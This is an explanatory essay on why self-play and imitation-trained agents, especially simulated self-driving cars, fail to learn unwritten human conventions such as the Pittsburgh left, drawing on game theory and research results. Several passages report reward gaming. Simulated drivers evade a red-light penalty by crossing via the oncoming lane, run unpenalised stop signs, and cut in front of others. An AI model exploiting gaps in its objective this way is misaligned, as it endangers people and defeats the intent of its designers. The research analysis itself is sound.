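# How learned policies break the unwritten conventions of shared environments

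## What an unwritten convention is and why people rely on it

People who share a road, an airfield, a game or an online forum coordinate much of what they do through conventions. A convention is a regular way of acting that each person follows because the others do, and that could have been different. Many conventions are unwritten, and people learn them by taking part. Artificial agents that have learned their behaviour from rewards, recordings of people or text now act in the same spaces. Such an agent can become good at its own task without learning the conventions around it.

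The "Pittsburgh left" is an unwritten convention among drivers in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. Two drivers are first in line on opposite sides of an intersection, waiting at a red light. One is signalling left and the other plans to go straight. When the light turns green, the driver going straight waits briefly so the other can turn first. The state's rule requires the opposite order. TribLIVE's *'Pittsburgh Left' seen by many as a local right* quotes the Pennsylvania Driver's Manual: "Drivers turning left must yield to oncoming vehicles going straight ahead."

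Each driver acts on a guess about the other. The turning driver expects the oncoming driver to wait, and the oncoming driver expects only one car to turn. According to Pittsburgh Magazine's *When Can You Make a Pittsburgh Left?*, the waiting driver often confirms the arrangement with a wave or a flash of the headlights. The article also reports a theory that the custom arose because the city's original streets had no left-turn lanes. On a narrow road, one car waiting to turn blocks everyone behind it. A local man whose pickup had collided with a turning truck defended the custom to TribLIVE for this reason.

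The convention fails when only one of the two drivers knows it. A visitor who sets off at the green light meets the turning car in the junction and has to brake hard or hit it. A visitor who wants to turn may not understand the other driver's wave, so both cars wait and the queue misses the green light. Neither visitor is a bad driver, and the first has the legal right of way.

Developers of self-driving cars encountered the Pittsburgh left early. In 2017 Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* reported that Carnegie Mellon University had taught its cars to wait at a green light for a full second or longer, until the junction cleared. The pause prevents a collision, but it doesn't help when the self-driving car is turning and a human driver is waving it through. By 2021 Argo AI was testing in Pittsburgh and six other cities, and Los Angeles Times'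 *Could the 'Pittsburgh left' help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021) described this range of cities as useful for learning about human behaviour as well as laws and signs. WPXI's *Waymo's autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo was driving autonomously in the city with a safety driver behind the wheel, and did not yet have state permission to remove the driver.

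### Coordination problems and focal points

Most philosophical work on convention starts from the account David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems, situations in which people want their actions to fit together and could achieve this in more than one way. His examples include two people whose telephone call has dropped (one should call back and the other should wait) and two rowers who need a common rhythm.

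A convention is a regularity that solves such a problem when it recurs. In the full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regularity R is a convention in a group when the following things hold and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow R.
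3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. If all but one follow R, everyone wants the last person to follow it too.
5. Some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have earned the same preference had the group settled on it.

Lewis later allowed for exceptions, which occur in any real traffic. Critics have disputed nearly every clause of his definition. Some reject the requirement of common knowledge. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as an isolated society might with its only language. The core of the definition has held up better: a convention solves a coordination problem, people follow it because they expect others to, and it could have been different.

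To explain how people arrive at the same solution without discussing it, Lewis drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, author of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling gave people coordination problems and no way to communicate, and they did much better than chance. They chose whichever option stood out, which Schelling called a focal point. A focal point does not have to be the best option. Lewis remarks that it could even be uniquely bad, so long as everyone notices it and expects the others to notice it.

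In daily life the usual focal point is whatever worked last time. Each success sets a precedent and strengthens the expectation that people will do the same again, which gives them a reason to do it. This can happen without any initial agreement, but the same things must stand out to everyone involved, which is less safe to assume of a machine than of people.

### A game for two drivers

Suppose two drivers, A and B, approach each other on a narrow road with no markings. Each can keep left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If they choose differently, they collide and each gets −10. In each cell below, driver A's payoff comes first.

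| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A keeps right** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers keep left, a driver who switches alone drops from a payoff of 1 to −10, and the same is true if both keep right. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice, and they are equally good.

If A believes that B will keep left with probability *p*, keeping left gives A an expected payoff of *p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 10, and keeping right gives 1 − 11*p*. Left is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. At exactly one half, both choices yield −4.5, so two drivers who each toss a coin are also in equilibrium. That equilibrium is poor and unstable, because even a slight lean to one side makes that side better for both.

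The payoffs in the table don't favour left or right, so a driver who knows them all and reasons perfectly will still do no better than the coin toss. To do better, the driver has to learn from outside the game which side people in the area drive on.

The table also shows why a vague idea of the local practice may not be enough. If A can also stop and let B find a way past, with a payoff of 0, driving on by the left is better only when 11*p* − 10 is above zero, so A must be more than 91% sure that B will match. Lewis makes a similar point with a game in which the better match has a payoff of 3, the safer match has a payoff of 1, and aiming for the better match and missing has a payoff of −26. A player should aim for the better match only if more than 90% sure that the other player will too, so someone who is 80% sure should make the safer choice.

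A convention provides that confidence with little effort. As *Convention for One* points out, people on a pavement could walk wherever they liked and adjust when they met, but keeping to one side means they don't have to think about it.

In the Pittsburgh left, one driver must go and the other must wait, and each would presumably rather go first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an impure coordination problem because the parties' interests partly conflict. There are still two stable solutions, since both drivers prefer either order to a crash. Local custom lets the left-turning driver go first, although Pennsylvania law requires that driver to yield.

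### Convention, law, norm and habit

Driving on the right is both a law and a convention in the United States. Lewis thought the law made little difference to its being a convention, because if he expected everyone else to drive on the left he would too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". In his view, punishment adds little when it agrees with a convention, and the convention outweighs it when they conflict. The claim about conflict is most convincing where defying the convention means a head-on collision. Drivers at a Pittsburgh junction have less reason to follow the local custom, and plenty presumably do wait their turn. Still, the custom survives even though failing to yield on a left turn is a traffic violation in Pennsylvania, as Pittsburgh Magazine notes. Claims Journal reports a similar case near Ann Arbor, Michigan, where rush-hour drivers regularly cross a double yellow line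 to queue for a left turn onto a freeway. A car programmed only with the traffic code would misjudge what the drivers around it were about to do.

A norm is a shared classification of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, which people uphold through their reactions to one another. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reading the Room* that these reactions, or sanctions, may reveal little. People go silent, avoid the offender or stop cooperating, often without indicating which rule the offender broke. Some norms, such as many dress codes, solve no coordination problem. A convention can also exist with hardly any norm attached. If the wrong person calls back after a dropped call, the two lose a minute and probably think no more about it.

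Still, the two tend to grow together. Lewis argued that anyone who breaks a convention acts against other people's preferences as well as their own, and so invites reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert agreed that this may often happen but denied that it makes something a convention. On her view, a convention is something a group has jointly accepted as the thing to do, so a social circle can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even when few of its members still send them. If Lewis is right, someone building an agent should be able to learn much about people's conventions from a good record of what they do, but on Gilbert's view the builder also needs to know what people object to.

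A habit is something a person does regularly whether or not others do it too. Pittsburgh drivers tend to slow down in tunnels, according to Pittsburgh Magazine, and it seems unlikely that they do it because they expect other drivers to. A rough test for a habit is whether a person would keep doing it if everyone else stopped.

The test leaves some cases in doubt. In the "California stop", drivers roll through a stop sign when no traffic is crossing. This looks like a widespread illegal habit rather than a convention, because there is nobody to coordinate with, at least until the driver behind starts to count on it. *Convention for One* makes habits and conventions even harder to separate by arguing that a single person can have conventions. Someone who always feeds the cats just before bed is coordinating with their later self, who would otherwise have to remember whether the cats had eaten.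 The paper treats convention as a vague category with clear and borderline cases, which seems right for traffic too.

### Why conventions stay tacit

A tacit convention is one that people learn from practice and not from a written rule. Such conventions stay unwritten partly because people can follow them without being able to state them. Lewis says that two rowers easily fall into a shared rhythm but would struggle to describe it. He was also sure that Americans drive on the right, because he had seen it many times, yet he doubted that he could cite a single occasion.

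A precedent can also be ambiguous. Lewis imagines that yesterday he telephoned a friend, the line dropped, and he called back. Today the friend telephones him and the line drops again. The precedent could mean that Lewis should call back, because he did so yesterday, or that the friend should, as the original caller. People still coordinate because they mostly notice the same similarities between cases, and because further cases rule out the wrong reading. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, residents settled on having the original caller call back. Newcomers heard about this from someone or learned it through experience.

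The Pittsburgh left has similar conditions. It applies to the first car in the queue when the light changes and there is no green arrow. A driving-school owner told Pittsburgh Magazine that it becomes risky with two oncoming lanes, because one driver's wave does not commit the driver in the next lane. It is less clear whether a wave or a blink must come first, since some drivers go without either.

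The conditions attached to a convention tend to surface when somebody breaks them. In 2016 Le'Veon Bell, then a running back for the Pittsburgh Steelers, complained online about a driver who had cut across in front of him and put out a hand in thanks: "I never gave you the blinkers!" Bell stated the signalling rule clearly, but only because the driver had broken it. When everyone complies, there is nothing to remark on, so written accounts of a convention are likely to be less complete than the practice itself.

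### What a learned agent is trained to do

An agent's policy is the learned mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, developers define a reward, a number that scores outcomes, and let the agent try different actions. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This usually takes far more experience than a person would need, so developers tend to train agents in simulation, where they also have to decide how the other agents behave. In self-play, the other agents are copies of the learner or agents that train alongside it.

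Behavioural cloning trains a policy from recorded examples instead of by trial and error. Developers record pairs of situations and actions, such as a view of the road and what the driver did next, and train the policy to predict the recorded action in each situation.

Both methods can meet their own objectives and still produce an agent that breaks the convention. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) give the example of self-driving cars that learn in a virtual world to avoid crashing into one another, but drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they will enter. They call two conventions incompatible when combining one agent's policy from the first with the other agents' policies from the second does not produce an equilibrium.

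In the two-driver game, two agents that train together may settle on keeping right through some accident early in training. They then score 1 at every meeting, the highest score the game allows, so more training of the same kind gives them no reason to change. On a road where people keep left, either agent would score −10 at every meeting. Behavioural cloning learns from recorded human behaviour, which ought to help, but a policy could predict nearly every recorded action correctly and still miss the brief hesitation at a green light. That mistake would barely raise its average error, but the car would drive into the side of someone making a Pittsburgh left.

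## How training by reward settles on a convention people do not use

In the two-driver game, a very small random bias can tip a pair of agents towards one side of the road. A new policy chooses more or less at random. Suppose it happens to keep left 51% of the time, and the other driver, which is a copy, does the same. Keeping left then has an expected payoff of −4.39 and keeping right −4.61, so the training algorithm makes left a little more likely for both the learner and its copy.

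The policy then keeps left more and more often, because the advantage of doing so grows. When both cars keep left 60% of the time, left is better by 2.2 points instead of 0.22, and at 90% it is better by 8.8. Training ends with both cars keeping left at practically every meeting. If the policy had started at 49%, the same process would have ended with both cars keeping right. The initial difference can come from the random numbers used to set up the network or from a few lucky meetings early in training.

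The reward does not steer the cars toward the side people use, because it counts only safe passes and crashes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to underspecification, meaning that there are often many different ways to maximise the same reward. A developer watching the training run sees the average reward rise from about −4.5 to 1, and would see the same curve if the cars were settling on the other side.

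*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes "arbitrary conventions that only work among agents trained together" as a frequent result of self-play. A developer can look for them with cross-play, which tests agents from separate training runs together. If one run produced agents that keep left and another produced agents that keep right, they will crash. However, cross-play does not show which side people use.

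### Why two-player contests escape the problem

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go without any records of human games. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain this with an old result about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every such game has a value, *v*, the first player's payoff when both play perfectly. A first player using a strategy from any equilibrium is guaranteed at least *v*, and an opponent using a strategy from any other equilibrium holds the first player to at most *v*. When the two meet, the first player gets exactly *v* and neither can do better by changing strategy, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds.

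A human opponent who plays badly only makes things easier for the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent takes a branch where the best reply would leave it with 3 points, but the person replies badly and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent takes a branch that could earn both players 8, but the person chooses wrongly and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

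The guarantee holds only when there are exactly two players, their interests are exactly opposed, and training has reached an equilibrium. Driving doesn't meet the second condition, because all drivers want to avoid a crash. A third player can also break the guarantee, even when the players are competing for a fixed prize. Two of them can gain by working together against the third, but they have to settle on the same way of doing it.

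### Ten cars on a grid

Keeping left and keeping right are incompatible conventions in Lerer and Peysakhovich's sense. A left-keeper among right-keepers is not in equilibrium, because it would gain 11 points at every meeting by switching to the right. As argued above, this cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any two equilibria are compatible.

In 2019 Lerer and Peysakhovich tested whether self-play would produce such conventions in a simple traffic game. Ten agents started at the edges of a grid and travelled to goals. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and then received a new one. It lost 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Each agent could observe nearby agents and the direction of its goal. The researchers ran the training 20 times, for 800,000 episodes each time.

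The reward did not specify a side of the road, but the groups settled on one. When the researchers averaged the agents' movements at each point on the grid, they found that some groups drove on the left and others on the right. Agents in all the groups earned high rewards among themselves, but an agent earned less when the researchers moved it into a group of nine that used the other side. Agents could also avoid collisions by never moving. To keep them from getting stuck doing this, the researchers had to raise the collision penalty gradually over the first 400,000 episodes.

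There can be many more than two possible conventions. In another of their experiments, a "speaker" could use any of 20 symbols to tell a "listener" which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Speakers and listeners that had trained together did well, but those from different pairs did poorly.

Training can favor one equilibrium over another. In one game, two agents moved around an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. A plant was worth 1 point to whoever stepped on it. The stag was worth 5 points to each agent if both stepped on it at the same moment, and nothing otherwise. Early in training, each agent's partner moved at random, so going for the stag almost never earned points, and the agents learned to collect plants. None of the pairs trained by ordinary self-play learned to hunt together, although hunting would have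 earned them more. Joint hunting has a small basin of attraction, meaning that few starting points lead to it.

An agent like this would be a poor partner for people who hunt together, however often the developer repeated the training. The Pittsburgh left, in which a driver turns across the oncoming lane as soon as the light turns green, has a similar structure. The turn earns reward only if the oncoming driver already tends to wait, and untrained copies of the agent don't, so self-play might fail to learn the custom much more than half the time.

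### What a mismatch costs

Suppose people keep right and training is equally likely to produce an agent that keeps left or right. Every trained agent scores 1 in self-play. Among people, an agent that keeps right still scores 1, but one that keeps left always crashes and scores −10, so the average across training runs is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5. Two drivers who choose sides by coin toss get the same average, so by this measure training has achieved nothing. However, the coin-tossers crash half the time, while any given trained agent crashes either always or never. A developer who trains only one agent cannot tell from its training score which kind it is.

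Traffic involves many such choices. Drivers need to know, for example, who goes first at a narrow gap and whether flashed headlights are an invitation or a warning. If there are five independent conventions with two options each, and training is equally likely to settle on either option, an agent matches all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If something in the set-up raised the chance of a match to 80% for each convention, the agent would match all five about a third of the time. Real conventions are also linked, as the side for overtaking is to the side for driving, so five conventions may involve fewer than five independent choices. Many mismatches are also far less serious than a crash.

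### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) came close to a controlled test of this reasoning by using the same basic training method on two-player and seven-player versions of the board game Diplomacy.

In Diplomacy, seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. The players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A neighbouring unit, including another player's, can strengthen an attack by supporting it, but the support order must name the exact move the attacker makes. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot exchange messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) describes how people signal through their orders instead. A player can propose an alliance by supporting someone's move, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. Players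 can even make suggestions through orders that the rules do not allow. The rule book does not give these signals a meaning, so newcomers have to learn them from other players.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, it played 26 games against top players from an online Diplomacy site, who could practise against it first. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, and it won all 13 of its games as Austria. DORA was better than the best people, but a program that the researchers trained purely to exploit it won about 90% of the time, which showed that DORA had not fully converged.

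The researchers put one agent among six copies of another in the seven-player game. Equally strong players would each average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. Two of the programs in these games had learned from human play. Paquette and colleagues built DipNet to predict people's orders, using a collection of more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot adds a search for better moves.

| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
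|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored 22.8% among the DipNets, which is somewhat better than average, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same opponents. Among the SearchBots, DORA did somewhat worse than average. These results are hard to explain by a lack of skill at the larger game, because a single SearchBot got almost nowhere among six DORAs. The games between the two DORA runs are even harder to explain by skill, because both runs used the same method and rules, yet each agent did badly as an outsider in the other's group.

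The researchers also used their method to train an agent starting from networks that had already learned from human games. This agent scored 36.3% when it played alone against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six DORAs. The starting networks seem to have determined which opponents the agent did well against.

All the opponents in the seven-player games were programs, so the results don't directly show how DORA would have done against people. DipNet is an imperfect stand-in for human players, since it predicted about 61% of individual human orders correctly, even with the player's preceding orders supplied. Bakhtin and colleagues inferred from the pattern of scores that the equilibria differed, and did not identify a particular signal or alliance that DORA got wrong.

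Having more than two players does not always cause this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play without human data had already reached superhuman level in six-player poker. A likely reason is that poker players have little reason to help one another, whereas an attack in Diplomacy often fails unless a neighbour has written the matching support order.

### Cooking with people

Diplomacy players are rivals even when they cooperate. Carroll and colleagues removed the rivalry in their 2019 study, which did include people. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and all the points. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns 20 points. The study used five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks kept getting in each other's way and another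 in which neither cook could finish a dish alone.

The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in small populations of agents. They trained a third type with a partner cloned from recordings of people playing about 16 games per kitchen. They first tested each type with a second human model, cloned from held-out recordings. The self-play agents, which played excellently with copies of themselves, struggled to do as well as an agent that only imitated people. Some loss was unavoidable because the human model played worse than the agents. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the test partner, and the self-play agents fell far short of that agent too.

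Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each paired with one type of agent. The agents that had practised with a human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the other two. Across all the kitchens, their advantage was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01 against self-play). This result depends partly on the researchers' decision to leave out 41 games, many of them because the participant had stopped cooperating, apparently to see how the agent would react. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

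Carroll and colleagues cautiously described what the self-play agents were doing wrong. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents learned to use only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually expected traffic to go either clockwise or anticlockwise for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, and the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues compared this with the card game Hanabi, where agents trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

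Some participants adapted by working out which route the agent stuck to after picking up a soup and keeping out of its way. In effect, they adopted the agent's convention. The researchers suspect that this is why the self-play agent did less badly with people than with the human model, which could not learn. People can adapt this way to one partner in a short game, but drivers who meet an unfamiliar car once do not have time to.

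### Costs that the reward leaves out

A learned driver can also behave badly when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose cutting in front of another car adds 0.2 to a driver's reward by saving time and takes 0.5 from the reward of the driver behind, who has to brake suddenly. If every driver cuts in once and is cut off once, each ends up with −0.3, compared with 0 if nobody cuts in. Yet a driver gains 0.2 by cutting in, whatever the others do. If training adjusts each agent only by its own reward, every run will end with everyone cutting in. People limit this behaviour partly through sanctions such as honking, which simulators normally leave out.

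If an agent has learned the wrong equilibrium, such as keeping left, more training among people who keep right gives it a strong incentive to change, because it loses 11 points whenever it meets one. But more training among courteous drivers won't stop an agent from cutting in, because it loses no reward when they brake. Someone has to add a penalty to the reward for making others brake. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs, won't reveal the fault, because the agents all cut in and have all learned to cope with it.

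Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give examples involving written rules. They used self-play to train driving policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policies on real roads. Their reward penalised collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing red lights. It did not penalise running a stop sign, because the map did not distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs, where a car should stop only if it has to give way.

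In tests on a standard driving simulator, the agents often ran stop signs, and the researchers watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, the agent had no other vehicle to deal with, much like a driver making a "California stop". In 24%, the agent stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The agents also learned to exploit a gap in the red-light penalty. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so a car could avoid the penalty by using the oncoming lane to pass the line. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected were of this kind. Nearly all the rest occurred because the training environment and the test define running a red light differently. A gap in the penalty does not always lead to this behaviour, however. GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, ran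 hardly any red lights, although its lights and penalty were very similar as far as Sisask and colleagues know. They have no explanation for the difference.

Training by reward can make simulated drivers hurry even when the reward doesn't include speed. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their drivers 1 point for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Like most reinforcement learning, their method also discounts later rewards, here by 1% for each step of a tenth of a second. Drivers trained by plain self-play took 38 steps on average, and a goal reached after that long is worth 0.68 points. Versions that the researchers had kept close to human driving took 64 steps, which reduces the goal's value to 0.53. The faster drivers cut in, left smaller gaps and yielded less at junctions. They took roughly the same route as the recorded human drivers but went much too fast, so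 their positions were off by about 13 metres along the road and only 2.4 metres sideways.

### Whether more training would cure it

More training does not necessarily remove these failures. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained drivers by self-play for 100 billion agent steps and tested them along the way. Drivers with a simple reward caused almost no collisions at any stage when driving among others trained the same way. Among simulated cars that follow fixed rules for keeping their lane and distance, they caused about ten times as many, and this did not improve steadily with more training. A more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane-keeping, made the gap larger. In a separate comparison, the simple-reward drivers caused the most collisions of all among replays of recorded human traffic.

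Longer training can move a policy further from human behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their drivers' action probabilities with those of a policy trained to imitate people. Under plain self-play, the difference grew throughout training, while the drivers became steadily better at reaching their goals. The two-driver game would suggest this result, since an agent that has settled on driving on the left becomes more certain of that choice as training continues.

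When Cornelisse and colleagues increased the number of recorded road scenes used in training from 10 to 50,000, the collision rate of drivers trained only by self-play fell from 25.2% to about 2% in tests with replayed human traffic. Much of what looks like a clash of conventions may therefore result from training on too few varied scenes. Even with 50,000 scenes, the drivers' at-fault collision rate was still 1.5 percentage points higher with replayed human traffic than with copies of themselves. Adding half an hour of human driving data cut that gap to about 0.2 points. Some collisions are unavoidable because the replayed cars cannot react, though the at-fault measure excludes many of these. The drivers probably also learned part of the human convention from the scenes, because each car's start and goal came from a real journey and so tended to lie on the side of the road that people use.

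GigaFlow is the best evidence that scale helps in driving. Its developers varied the reward weights from car to car, so that each agent met cautious, aggressive and careless versions of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues call the approach highly effective, though it required ten days of training and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms, so the result depends heavily on design as well as scale.

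More training does little to make up for a penalty missing from the reward, because it makes the agent better at earning the reward as written. Sisask and colleagues trained two policies on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, and both ran stop signs.

Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each kitchen, and they suggested that one agent for all possible kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using software that can generate billions of solvable coordination tasks. Their agents trained with a single partner and no human data, yet they worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods did. The researchers conclude that the variety of tasks led the agents to learn general norms.

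Some habits, such as moving out of a partner's way, are useful in nearly any kitchen, and an agent could probably learn them this way. The same training would not teach it which side of the road people drive on, because left and right work equally well in every simulated town. With enough variety in training, an agent might learn to watch which side its partner takes and follow. That would take a second or two in a kitchen, but on a narrow road the agent has to choose correctly the first time it meets someone.

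## How imitation of people can still miss the convention

Recordings of people contain information that a simple reward lacks, which can include conventions that nobody has noticed or could state. If a developer records drivers who keep left and trains a policy to predict their actions, the policy should keep left the first time it meets a person. But a policy trained this way, by behavioural cloning, can still get the convention wrong on the road.

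### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A clone's actions affect what it sees next. If it sets off slightly too early when a light turns green in Pittsburgh, it may face a car turning across its path. The recordings contain few examples of what to do there, because drivers who know the custom let the turning car go first. The clone's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and another mistake can put it in an even less familiar situation.

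Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations people get into, the clone chooses a different action from the person with probability *ε*. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

*J*(clone) ≤ *J*(person) + *T*²*ε*.

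One factor of *T* comes from the clone's *T* chances to make its first mistake, and the other from the fact that it can then get every remaining step wrong. In some tasks, the total error does grow this fast.

The bound is much better if the clone has an error rate of *ε* in the situations it gets into itself:

*J*(clone) ≤ *J*(person) + *uTε*.

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if a person could recover within a few steps. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and *u* = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1, compared with 10 under the first bound. Doubling the number of steps raises these limits to 0.2 and 40.

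Ross and colleagues designed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to get the better bound. The clone acts, and a person supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The developers add these examples to the data, train a new clone on the expanded data and repeat. The data then show how to recover from the clone's typical mistakes. The method is awkward for driving because many of the useful situations are dangerous. People who follow a convention without thinking about it may also find it hard to say what they would have done.

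In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving until it predicted 97–99% of the recorded actions correctly. They then let it control one car among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. It reached its goal 44% of the time, collided 14% of the time and left the road 19% of the time. Unfamiliar scenes explain only a little of this, since it reached its goal just 52% of the time in the 200 scenes it had trained on.

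Compounding error also explains only part of the problem. The training data came only from the cars that had made the recordings. When the clone controlled those cars, it reached the goal 73% of the time, not far below the 78% achieved by the drivers' own actions when rounded to the simulator's set of options. It did much worse when it controlled other cars, whose situations the training data covered less well.

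More data has since greatly reduced the collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their self-play drivers with SMART, an imitation-learning system. With 10 minutes of human data, SMART caused a collision in 25.0% of tests among replayed human traffic. With 52 days of data and further "closed-loop" training, in which the model practised on the results of its own actions, it did so in 1.6%. But when SMART controlled all the road users in a scene, 53.5% of them left the road, hardly fewer than the 55.8% with 10 minutes of data. One possible reason is that replayed people keep to sensible positions whatever the clone does, whereas every road user in a scene full of clones can make mistakes.

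Robotics researchers have reduced compounding error with action chunking, in which a robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before predicting again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as a steering angle, errors can grow as 2^*H* over *H* steps, which is even faster than *T*². With chunks of *k* actions, the worst case is about (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*). Over 20 steps, chunks of five reduce the factor from about a million to about 1,300. For systems that are stable without correction, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that long enough chunks limit the error however long the task is.

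The 2026 paper also found that a robot does about as well if it predicts each action from an older observation. Either way, the robot reacts late. The delay may not matter when it is reaching for a cup, but a car acting on what the road looked like half a second ago could miss the start of another driver's turn.

### Learning the wrong cue

Even a clone that stays in familiar situations can respond to the wrong thing. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a clone that learns from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very accurately, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to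 learn to respond to the pedestrian, and it drives better.

Ordinary tests of prediction can be misleading because a policy that predicts human actions better may still drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game with two policies trained to imitate people, only one of which received a history of its car's positions. The policy with the history was better at predicting human actions it had not trained on. However, it averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, though the numbers varied widely, and needed more than twice as many interventions.

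A policy that learns to imitate people from a history of observations can easily learn to repeat the previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording stores ten decisions a second, a policy that always repeats the previous action gets 299 of the 300 decisions right, but on the road it never sets off. Conventions about who goes first apply when a driver changes from waiting to going, which is the decision this policy gets wrong.

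A clone could also learn the Pittsburgh left from the wrong cue. The recorded drivers pause because the car opposite is signalling left. If most of the pauses happen at narrow junctions, the clone may associate pausing with narrow roads. It would then hold up traffic at a narrow junction where nobody wants to turn, and drive into a turning car at a wide one.

More recordings help only if they separate the real cue from the false one. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, some cloned policies that relied on a false cue caught up when they were trained on many more demonstrations, and others never did. To correct the problem, the researchers trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by trying the policies out and comparing their rewards. This needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger.

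The problem was still common according to *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of where people looked to guide what a clone attends to. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may work out the cup's position from the bowl, and more demonstrations with the same arrangement would not correct this. Gaze data could show that a driver was watching another car's indicator, but drivers also look at many things that don't affect what they do.

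### Conventions that hardly appear in the data

Some conventions apply so rarely that a clone has almost no examples to copy. In many places, drivers with a green light wait so that a funeral procession can stay together. Suppose a driver meets a procession once in every 1,000 hours. SMART's 52 days of data (1,248 hours) would contain about one encounter. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's half hour of data would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing any.

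Training does little to make a clone learn from so few examples. If processions account for one decision in 100,000, getting all of them wrong raises the error rate by only 0.001 percentage points. The clone is also likely to drive into the procession with high confidence, because nearly all its examples of a green light show cars setting off. Roadworks can cause the same problem when drivers take turns through a gap with no signal showing whose turn it is.

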